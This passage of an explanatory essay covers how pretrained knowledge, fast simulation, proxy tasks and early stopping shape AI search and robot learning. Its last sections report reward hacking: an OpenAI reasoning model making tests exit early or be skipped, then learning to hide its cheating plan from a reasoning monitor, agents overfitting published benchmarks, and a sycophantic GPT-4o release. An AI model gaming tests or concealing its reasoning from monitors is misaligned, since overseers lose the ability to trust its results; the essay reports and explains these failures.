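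Searching for a program instead of a list of points also helped. For a related problem, FunSearch found a few lines of code that generate a collection of 237,984 vectors. A search that picked the vectors one by one would almost certainly not have found that collection. Because the researchers could read the code, they could add knowledge during the search as well as before it. They noticed that one program treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result.

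Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed that FunSearch's language model used little information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. Their results depended little on which model they used, as long as it had been trained on enough code.

#### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described a successor to FunSearch that relies much more on the language model. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines. Its prompts can include earlier programs, their results, equations and research papers. It uses two models, a fast one that supplies many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally supplies better ones. It needs only thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

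This thousandfold reduction in trials, which comes from better guesses, can allow more demanding tests instead of reducing total computation. FunSearch needed evaluations that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per candidate. At those limits, a million FunSearch evaluations would take about 330,000 hours, and 3,000 AlphaEvolve evaluations would take 300,000.

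AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 and also works on much larger matrices when applied repeatedly. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers and can be reused in the same way.

AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard gradient-based search program and improved it over 15 successive edits. For each version, the evaluator recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how many of its random starts reached that number. A version could therefore score higher by finding a good method more reliably, without finding a better one.

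Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, up from the previous record of 592. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines at Google that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

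The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated two of the mathematical searches to find out which parts mattered. Results became clearly worse when the model always saw the original program instead of the best ones so far, so the model's knowledge doesn't replace selection. They also became worse when the prompt left out information about the problem. On matrix multiplication, where the researchers tested more changes, using only a small model also made results worse. No test replaced the model's edits with random ones, so the tests show that better knowledge helps, but not how many trials it saves compared with having no knowledge.

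### How much the longer search adds

The early suggestions in such a search may already contain most of what the model knows. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The typical run found its best program after about 75 rounds on mathematical problems and about 49 on programming contests. That program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on contests. Most of the other edits didn't help, but nobody could have known in advance which ones to skip.

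The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Some of this repetition is probably harmless, since short, common lines recur in any program. But the share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests the models were running out of new ideas.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, such as step sizes. They used *Bayesian optimization*, a standard method that chooses each new setting based on the results so far. With 24 trials, this tuning matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of 15 programs. In one case, the run had reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program reached 0.886. The language model had found the structure of these programs, but in the later rounds it was an inefficient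 way to tune their numbers.

Repeating single steps gave further evidence that much of the progress came from what the model and prompt already contained. The researchers took 36 prompts from notable points in the runs and gave each to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered 76 per cent of the original score, so a breakthrough didn't usually depend on one lucky sample.

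Edits that brought in an existing software library were the most likely to raise the score, increasing the odds of an improvement 3.6-fold. This fits the idea that progress came from existing human work, but there were only 104 such edits, and they were the only type that the automatic labelling did not identify reliably.

A comparison with much simpler search methods had a similar outcome. *RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) looked for sets of 11 points in three dimensions and 21 points in four, all with whole-number coordinates. However one divides the points into two groups, the shapes that the groups span must not share a point with whole-number coordinates. The score counts these shared points, so a solution scores zero. Nobody knows whether solutions exist.

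A greedy search that moved one point at a time reached a score of one from 27 of 1,000 starting positions in three dimensions, and from 25 of 1,000 in four. An AlphaEvolve-style search also reached one, after seven edits in three dimensions and eleven in four, and did not improve in the rest of its 20 edits. Each of its programs could check up to 1,000 sets of points, and there was only one run per dimension. The experiment shows that a program-writing model and a very simple rule can get stuck at the same score, but not which method is more efficient, because Xu and colleagues did not give them equal amounts of computation.

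Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system that can run on freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, which also suggests that the details of AlphaEvolve are not essential.

*EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) evolved programs that predict events or fill gaps in data. Each search made 100 calls to a language model, took 14 to 37 minutes and cost less than a dollar. One program predicted the next event in medical records with 87.8 per cent accuracy, although the search had never used those records. The best neural network in the comparison reached 85.5 per cent. Another program filled long gaps by finding a similar earlier stretch of the same data and copying what came next.

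Berghaus credits the results partly to the model's prior knowledge of statistics and algorithms. He notes that a paper proposing a similar way of copying patterns appeared too late for the model to have read it, so the model seems to have found the idea independently. But he traces the search for recurring patterns in data to a 2002 paper, so the model probably already knew the main part of the idea.

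### Why reinforcement learning needs a head start

These searches improve the programs without changing the model. Reinforcement learning does change the model, but both methods need prior knowledge because they must have some successes to build on.

Suppose the answer to a problem is five tokens long. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token the same chance, so on average it writes the right answer once in 10^25 attempts. At a million attempts a second, that takes about 300 billion years. Until the first right answer, every attempt scores the same, so the model learns nothing.

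A pretrained model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time needs 20 attempts on average to succeed once. If it tries a problem 16 times, it has a 56 per cent chance of solving it at least once. Across a thousand such problems, its 16,000 attempts produce about 800 right answers, which the same simple reward can now select.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from knowledge, despite its name. The "Zero" means that the company applied reinforcement learning without first training the model on worked solutions. The starting model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and it solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to 71 per cent.

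Reinforcement learning can start from random parameters if an untrained model sometimes succeeds. AlphaZero could start this way because one of two equally bad players can still win. A difficult mathematics problem, however, stays difficult when the model attempting it is a beginner.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If the model must already succeed occasionally, reinforcement learning might only make existing abilities more reliable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. The models solved more problems on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models solved more when given a large number of attempts. A model that solves a problem only 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts,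 so an ability can be present long before it is useful. Training made the models more consistent but also narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du showed in the same year that much of the benefit is possible without any training. They sampled answers in a way that makes a model's likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Raising these numbers to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent increases the most likely answer's probability to 61 per cent. Karan and Du applied this idea to whole chains of reasoning and came close to the results of reinforcement learning on several tests, though each answer took more computation.

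Other experiments found abilities that seem to be new. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks. It learned to solve some that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that the model could not have seen in earlier training. Once the model had learned each function, the researchers rewarded it for solving problems that combined two of them. It then got better at combining more than two, which it had not practised.

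These results are compatible if training can build new skills out of parts the model already has. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tested this with small models whose entire training they controlled. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do only when the tasks were slightly beyond their existing abilities. On tasks the models had already mastered, it only made success more reliable, and tasks far beyond their abilities gave them too little to learn from.

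### Random changes to a trained model

Pretraining also makes it easier to find improvements by blind guessing. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola made many copies of a model, added random numbers to each copy's parameters, and tested the copies on a task. Copies that did better than the original were extremely rare for small models but made up a substantial share for large, well-trained ones. Gan and Isola then kept the best copies and combined their answers by vote, which was competitive with standard reinforcement learning.

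The method is close to unguided search, but it works because pretraining starts it in a region where solutions are dense. This also helps explain how an evolution strategy could tune billions of parameters with thirty trials per step.

However, an altered copy can score better without gaining a new ability. It may only be putting its answers in the required format, or relying more on a habit that suits the test, as Qwen's model apparently did when it improved with random rewards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that useful adjustments are common near a trained model, but not that new abilities are.

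### Agents that work on training

Language models can also use what they know to improve how models learn. AlphaEvolve was given the task of speeding up the part of the training program for Gemini, Google's language model, that divides large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the hardware. The evaluator measured how long the multiplications took. AlphaEvolve made the operation 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, and it did in days work that had taken engineers months. Because Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, this was a small case of a system improving its own training. However, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that each round of such feedback takes months.

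Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project (2026) gives an agent more freedom. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. The agent can run about a hundred experiments overnight. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic described automated researchers that work on training methods.

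Open-ended research is harder because nobody can write down a complete test of whether a result is good. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. An agent can use measured running times to guide thousands of edits, while an expert's verdict comes only after a study is finished and is hard to get repeatedly. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. Still, the contrast suggests that an agent that knows how to write and run experiments also needs a quick way to find out whether it is answering the question well.

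### Has the cost only moved?

A defender of the argument from evolution can object that none of this is learning from nothing. Berghaus's search cost less than a dollar only because OpenAI had already trained the model, and OpenAI could train it only because people had written an enormous amount of text. On this view, the same work was merely done earlier.

We can check this by adding the earlier stages. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ord assumed that it learned from 10^13 tokens. If people spent one second writing each token, then at Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOPS for a human brain, the writing took 10^28 FLOP. That leaves out the thinking and experiments behind the text. A much more generous count includes everything everyone has ever thought. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and if they averaged about 30 years each, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP.

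| What the count includes | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Writing the text it learned from | 10^28 |
| All human thought | 10^35 |
| All animal brains in evolutionary history (Cotra) | 10^41 |

Including the writing multiplies GPT-4's compute by about 500, and including all human thought multiplies it by about five billion. Even the larger total is only a millionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution. But evolution produced the people who did the thinking, so the compute needed to produce GPT-4 from nothing also includes evolution's, shown in the last row. By that count, pretraining has saved no compute.

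The objection is therefore right about where the knowledge came from, but wrong about what it takes to build the next machine, because evolution and the writing of the human record don't have to happen again. A builder who can copy the record only has to store it and train on it.

Pretraining takes a lot of computation, but many tasks can start from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek used about 2.7 million processor-hours to pretrain the model behind R1-Zero and only about 100,000 for the reinforcement learning, so counting the reinforcement learning alone would understate the total by a factor of nearly 30. If a million tasks share the pretrained model, pretraining adds less than three processor-hours to each.

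Starting from shared knowledge works less well for problems people have written little about. A model's guesses about them may be hardly better than chance, so the search again needs many trials. AlphaEvolve's successes came mostly in mathematics and computing, which have a large literature and automatic tests.

Some of the remaining effort is human work that isn't included in the count of trials. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to present them to it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing early results. This work is harder to reuse across problems than pretraining,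 because a new problem usually needs its own evaluator.

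## Simulated time against real time

A search can make progress only as fast as its evaluator returns scores. Suppose a robot needs a billion trials to learn a task, and each trial lasts ten seconds. One robot practising day and night would take 10 billion seconds, or about 317 years. If 4,096 simulated robots practise at once, each at ten times real speed, they finish in under three days:

10^10 seconds ÷ (4,096 × 10) ≈ 244,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 days

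This calculation assumes that the learner can use 4,096 results at a time. If every trial depended on the result of the previous one, only one simulator could work at a time, and the search would take 32 years. If the learner could use 1,000 results at a time, it would take about twelve days. The calculation also omits the time the learner needs to work out what to change. The simulators finish a round of trials every second, so if the learner needed another second after each round, the total would double.

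The computers have to simulate 317 years of motion no matter how many simulators run at once. The result is useful only if the simulated robot moves enough like a real one.

### Thousands of years of practice

OpenAI Five, a program for the team strategy game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. OpenAI (2019) reported that the program had played about 45,000 years of the game in ten months by the time it beat the world champions. OpenAI's average of 250 years a day, about 91,000 times real time, covers only the 180 days on which training ran. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that restarts and returns to earlier versions spread those days over ten months.

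The team slowed each game to about half its normal speed, because the same machines could then play slightly more than twice as many at once. The overall speed came from the amount of hardware. According to OpenAI, an early version that played 180 years of games a day used 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics processors (GPUs), which are chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. The final version used up to 1,536 GPUs for the learning alone.

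After the program lost at a tournament in 2018, OpenAI gave it eight times as much computation. Most of the project's machines were already in use, so this meant training for longer. Meanwhile, the game's publisher kept changing the rules and the researchers kept changing the program. Starting again each time would have taken too long, so the researchers found ways to transfer the old network's skills to each new version, which they did more than twenty times.

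Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software calculated which turns would solve the puzzle, so the hand had to learn only how to make them. It practised for about 13,000 simulated years over several months, using 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. On the real hand, the best version completed a full-length sequence of turns in two of ten attempts.

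### Robots that learn in minutes

Walking takes much less practice. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot by simulating 4,096 copies of it on a single GPU. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and obstacles in under twenty. Earlier projects had needed 12 to 120 hours to train robots for rough ground.

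In the longer run, every copy took 24 steps of a fiftieth of a second each, and then the learner updated its network. It repeated this 1,500 times, so the total experience was

4,096 copies × 24 steps × 1,500 updates × 0.02 seconds ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 34 days.

Each copy ran for only twelve minutes of simulated time. No copy ran much faster than a real robot, and nearly all the speedup came from running thousands of copies at once. At the same overall rate, the billion ten-second trials would take one GPU about 47 days. Finishing them in under three days would take about 17 GPUs.

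Rudin and colleagues couldn't shorten the training much further by adding copies. With a fixed amount of data for each update, more copies meant fewer steps for each copy. The robots learned poorly with fewer than about 25 steps, or half a second, because the learning algorithm needs data on what follows an action to estimate how good the action was. Collecting more data for each update produced better walking but took longer.

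| Learner | Simulated experience | Wall-clock time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 10 months | up to 1,536 GPUs for learning, plus the machines that ran the games |
| OpenAI's robot hand | 13,000 years | several months | 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores |
| Four-legged robot on rough ground | 34 days | under 20 minutes | 1 GPU |

Humanoid robots now learn about as quickly. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU, then ran the learned programs on two models of real robot. The fastest result so far is in *XMimic and XSoma*, where Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to follow walking commands in 46 seconds on four much more powerful GPUs. That time excludes start-up, which adds 20 seconds to three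 minutes, and they have not yet tested the learned program on a real robot.

### Checking claims about speed

Simulator makers have claimed much higher speeds. The research team that released the simulator Genesis claimed 43 million frames per second, or 430,000 times real time, according to The Decoder's *Genesis speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430000x faster than reality*. Such figures usually add up the frames from all copies of the simulation running at once, which is how *GPUSimBench* (2026) defines the measure. If the Genesis total came from 30,000 copies, each ran at about 14 times real time.

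The scene, a robot arm holding its position, was also easy. A critic's blog post concluded that Genesis ran 150 times slower than claimed when the arm had to grasp something, but the Genesis team disputed that test with its own measurements. *A Survey* (2025) repeats a more modest claim, that Genesis is 2.7 to 11.8 times as fast as an older simulator, Isaac Gym. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) looked for the origin of the very large figures in the project's own description and found no speed there. The same review examined 47 papers that named a simulator of this type, and 19 of them did not state how many copies they ran, so readers cannot work out how fast a single copy was.

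Measured speeds for a whole humanoid robot are far lower than the headline claim. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reached about 340,000 steps per second, or 6,800 times real time, but only with a very simple model of which body parts could touch things. Another configuration peaked below 11,000 steps per second, about 210 times real time. Training would be slower still, because the test sent the robots no commands. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such figures also leave out the time spent restarting fallen robots and running the network that controls them. A timed training run, such as the one by Rudin and colleagues, is therefore better evidence of how long learning takes.

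### What faster physics gives up

A simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it calculates the forces, detects which parts are touching and works out how they push on each other. Halving the step length doubles the number of these calculations. Rudin and colleagues needed four steps for each of the robot's decisions because the simulated motors became unstable with fewer. They saved computing time by simulating collisions only for the robot's feet, legs and body.

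*Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) examined the trade-off between a simulation's speed and its reliability. Its simulator treats a flexible robot as a stack of disks. With five disks per section and a time step of five thousandths of a second, the simulation ran at 65 times real time on one processor thread. Using fewer disks made it faster but introduced so much error that the robot had trouble learning to lift things. Doubling the time step often worked, but the calculation sometimes failed when the robot touched many things at once.

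A faster simulation may not help the learner at all. *GS-Playground* (2026) reports that the simulator Isaac Lab ran faster when it calculated the physics only once per decision, but the robot then never learned to walk well. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing simulator, so it may not show Isaac Lab at its best.

A robot that does well in simulation usually does worse in the real world, a loss called the *reality gap*. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from assembly work. Simulated robots learned to turn a peg by pushing it against the back of its hole. The technique often failed on real robots because it depended on small details of contact that the simulator got slightly wrong.

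*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and accuracy fundamental. But *Ostrich* (2026) found it less strict when it compared simulators with recordings of a real wheeled robot crossing a pallet. The simulators' errors differed by at most 11 centimetres, while the largest time step each could use before becoming inaccurate differed by orders of magnitude. A better calculation method can therefore make a simulator much faster with little loss of accuracy.

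The errors that remained in that experiment came mostly from friction. The real robot turned more easily on some runs than on others, but friction in the simulators was always the same. A smaller time step can't correct this kind of error, because it only makes the solution to the wrong equations more precise.

### Randomised simulators

If nobody knows the exact friction, a designer can train the robot on many values at once, a method called *domain randomisation*. Each simulated copy gets its own friction, weights, delays or lighting, and a controller that works in all of them is more likely to work in the real world.

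The robot hand also needed randomisation for its vision. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to judge the cube's orientation from camera pictures. Without randomisation, its error was about 4 degrees on simulated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones, which is no better than guessing. With randomisation, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated pictures but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones, which made the network usable outside the simulator.

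They also compared ways of choosing the range of variation. In *automatic domain randomisation*, training starts in a single simulated world, and whenever the hand does well the range gets wider. They tested this on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times:

| Training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
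| Ranges chosen by people, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and with more hardware | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Simulator results alone would have favored the first method over the second. The comparison is a little unfair to the first, because the researchers had chosen its ranges for an earlier version of the hand and didn't adjust them. Each real score is also an average of only ten attempts. Still, an older controller's score on the real hand fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0 after changes to the equipment, so manually tuned ranges can go out of date quickly.

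Randomisation slows learning. Akkaya and colleagues found that wider ranges took longer to learn when the range was fixed from the start, and they suspected that a wide enough range would leave an untrained model with no successes to learn from. Widening the range gradually, like Minsky's graded sequence of problems, avoids this.

The trained hand took about 5.6 seconds on average to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds after many flips, but it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. It had apparently learned to infer the properties of the cube and hand during each attempt. The months of training were thus partly an outer loop that produced a controller with a very short inner loop of its own.

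### Practising in a learned model

A robot can also practise in a simulator that a neural network has learned from experience. This simulator, called a *world model*, predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. The robot repeatedly collects experience, uses it to improve the model, and practises inside the model.

Bohlinger and Peters trained a humanoid to walk using a network that predicted only how the robot's body moves, while ordinary code calculated the ground height and the rewards exactly. On the same GPU, the network could simulate 4,096 robots about 65 times faster than the physics simulator. The robot practised in stretches of 48 time steps, or about one second. With stretches of 32 time steps, it did not learn to avoid falling.

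The world model gives better feedback as well as more speed. A physics simulator normally outputs only what happened, but backpropagation through the world model shows how each action affected the reward. That is probably why training the humanoid took only an eighth as many steps in the physics simulator as the method of Seo and colleagues.

The remaining limit is that each update is a long chain of small calculations, each of which needs the previous result. An earlier program of this type trained hardly any faster on a powerful data-centre GPU than on a consumer one. Bohlinger and Peters partly avoided this limit in a second experiment, in which the humanoid imitates human movements, by running the collecting, modelling and practising at the same time on separate GPUs. An iteration then took as long as its slowest part instead of the sum of the parts, but each part worked with slightly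 outdated results from the others. Training therefore needed about 10 per cent more iterations, though the GPUs completed three times as many per second. The four GPUs together used slightly more computing time than the earlier program used on one, but the robot learned 3.7 times faster.

A learned model is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training data. In early versions of the walking experiment, the robot always added random variation to its movements while collecting experience, so the model had no data on movement without it. After about 45 minutes of training, the robot sank into a crouch when it moved without the variation, and in some tests it fell 61 per cent of the time. Bohlinger and Peters fixed this by leaving out the variation for half the robots.

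### Learning without a simulator

Some robots learn entirely in the real world, which avoids the reality gap. But real robots can't run faster than real time, and most laboratories have few of them. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds that robots wear out, break when they fall, and need people to pick them up. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) pointed out that tuning a learning method's settings on a real robot means repeating the whole training many times. They designed a method that needs little tuning and used it to teach a small four-legged robot to walk without a simulator.

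*DayDreamer* (2022) applied world models to four real robots. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. It needed so little real-world experience because it did most of its practising inside the model. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) cut the time to 20 minutes without a world model. *DayDreamer*'s hour is about 1/800 of the 34 days of experience that Rudin and colleagues used. Their robot also learned to climb stairs, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but it does show that there is little reason to limit practice when it takes little real time.

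More recent work on real robots rarely starts from nothing. In 2021 Laura Smith and colleagues took a four-legged robot that had learned in simulation and let it keep learning outdoors, where it got up by itself after falls. Jianlan Luo and colleagues taught robot arms precise assembly tasks in one to two and a half hours of real practice, but a person first demonstrated the tasks and then corrected mistakes. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot controller that first learned from large collections of recorded robot movements and then improved through practice and human corrections. On some of its hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the amount of work it completed.

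World models can also start with knowledge, and real practice has become feasible mostly because they now have much less to learn from it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, as one of the main recent examples. It first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings before it could plan movements for robot arms in new laboratories.

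### Results that nobody can hurry

A simulator needs equations or data that predict the result of a trial. For many tasks nobody has either, and the learner has to wait for the real result.

Since 1988, Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept twelve populations of bacteria growing in flasks, and the bacteria go through between six and seven generations a day. In 2003, after fifteen years and about 31,500 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The simulated populations in Lenski's Avida experiment went through nearly 16,000 generations, which would take the bacteria more than six years.

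The researchers could avoid starting again because they had frozen samples along the way. In 2008, Zachary Blount and colleagues reported that bacteria revived from later samples sometimes evolved the ability again, while those from early samples did not. Restarting from a promising point saves trials, as it did in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it doesn't shorten the time bacteria take to produce a new generation.

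Tests on people are easier to run in parallel. A website can try two designs on a million visitors in a day. But testing whether visitors will still be satisfied in a year takes a year, however many visitors there are. Companies therefore look at early reactions, which can mislead them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with almost anything, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback in training. One of the rewards came from the thumbs up and thumbs down that users gave to single answers.

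Long projects are worse, because each trial is slow and few people can run many at once. A learner that judged ways of running a company by their results after a year would complete only ten rounds in ten years. Even if it could pick the best of a million companies in each round, those choices would give it at most 200 bits of information.

A learner can avoid part of the delay by predicting the result, as Samuel's checkers program did, but its predictions are reliable only if the learner has checked them against enough finished games. Natural selection had an advantage here because it acted on the consequences of animals' whole lives. A machine that trains on short tasks gets no direct practice at avoiding mistakes whose effects appear years later.

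### Proxy tasks and early stopping

When the full test is too slow, researchers often use a proxy task, as *AutoML-Zero* did with its compressed photographs. A proxy doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose the proxy scores and the true scores both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is *r* (1 if they always agree, 0 if they are unrelated). If a candidate scores *z* standard deviations above average on the proxy, its true score is on average

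*r* × *z*

standard deviations above average. The best of 1,000 candidates typically scores about 3.2 on the proxy. With a correlation of 0.9 its true score is about 2.9, and with a correlation of 0.3 it is still about 1. If the full test takes 400 times as long, a learner that insisted on it could test only two or three candidates in the same time, and the best of three is on average only 0.85 above average. So even a poor proxy can be the better choice when it is quick enough.

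In 2025, Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured how well small language models predict which training text will produce the best larger model. They trained models with 150 million parameters on each of 25 collections of text and compared the collections in pairs. In about 80 per cent of the pairs, the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better model with a billion parameters, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

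Simulation can also stand in for real-world tests of finished robot controllers. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026) reports that one round of the company's tests takes less than half an hour in simulation but would take more than 200 hours on a real robot. To check the simulator, the company tested three controllers on 14 tasks, with 200 attempts at each, both in simulation and on real robots. The correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.90, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.93.

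These are the vendor's own figures, and much of the correlation may come from differences between tasks, since a task that is hard in reality is probably hard in simulation too. A developer mainly wants to know which controller is better, and three controllers are too few to show how reliably the simulator ranks them. Genesis AI also tried a quicker proxy, which measured how closely each controller's actions matched recorded ones. The three controllers scored almost the same on it, although their real performance differed.

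*Early stopping* uses the first part of a test as a proxy for the whole. A widely used version, successive halving, gives all the candidates a short trial, drops the worst, gives the survivors a longer trial, and repeats. Suppose there are 81 candidates and the full test takes 81 hours:

| Round | Candidates left | Total hours each has had by the end | Hours of work added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
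| 2 | 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 54 |

Early stopping cuts total machine time from 6,561 hours to 297, a more than twentyfold reduction. But it saves no wall-clock time for someone with 81 machines, because the winner still has to run for 81 hours.

A short test also drops candidates that start slowly. In 2018 Arber Zela and colleagues found that rankings of neural networks after very short training correlated little with their rankings after long training. With the walking robots, a short test could have rejected a good candidate or passed a bad one. After 500 of the 1,500 updates, the robots that Rudin and colleagues trained could cross slopes but still had trouble climbing stairs, which they later mastered. The humanoid that sank into a crouch after 45 minutes would have passed any test in the first few minutes.

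A proxy can also fail because a treatment changes the proxy without changing what it stands for. Doctors knew that people with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. In a large American trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Doctors had observed the original correlation in people who weren't taking the drugs, so it didn't show what would happen when a drug suppressed the heartbeats.

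### When a learner exploits the evaluator

A search that optimises a proxy can find candidates that score well on the proxy but fail at the real task. *Physical AI* lists ways this can happen in a robot simulator. A learner may find that parts can pass through each other, that jitter in the calculation gives it a push it would not get in reality, or that a contact sticks when it should slide.

Robert Feldt documented an extreme case in the 1990s. He evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands, and the simulator scored them higher for putting less force on the aircraft and its pilot. Almost at once, evolution produced programs with nearly perfect scores. They braked so hard that they would have destroyed a real aircraft, but the force was too large a number for the computer to store and rolled over to zero.

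In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a similar failure during the training of one of the company's reasoning models. The model wrote code, and automatic tests determined its reward. It learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run, in a way that the environment counted as success. It also learned to cause the tests to be skipped. It used these tricks throughout its training tasks until the researchers repaired the environment.

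The researchers also had a second language model check the first one's written reasoning, which often included a plan to cheat. The second model caught most of the cheating. But when they made its verdict part of the reward and trained for long enough, the first model learned to get past this check too, by cheating without writing down its plan.

Models can also exploit an evaluator in ordinary use. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu had agents write a fast program and compared its speed on the published tests with its speed on tests he had kept back. The program appeared to be 40 per cent faster than existing software on the published tests, but was four times slower on the relevant hidden ones. Even this was an improvement, which he got by telling the agents that hidden tests existed, and that had worked better than telling them not to cheat.

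Speed makes these failures more likely. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits an error in the evaluator, and one in a billion solves the task. A slow search of a thousand candidates will almost certainly find neither. A fast search of a billion will find about a thousand exploits and one solution, all with top scores. Randomising the simulator removes some of the exploits, because an exploit then has to work in every version to keep its high score. The remaining candidates have to go through the slow test. If that test takes an hour and only one finalist in a thousand solves the task, finding it takes about 500 hours on average, even if the fast search took a minute.
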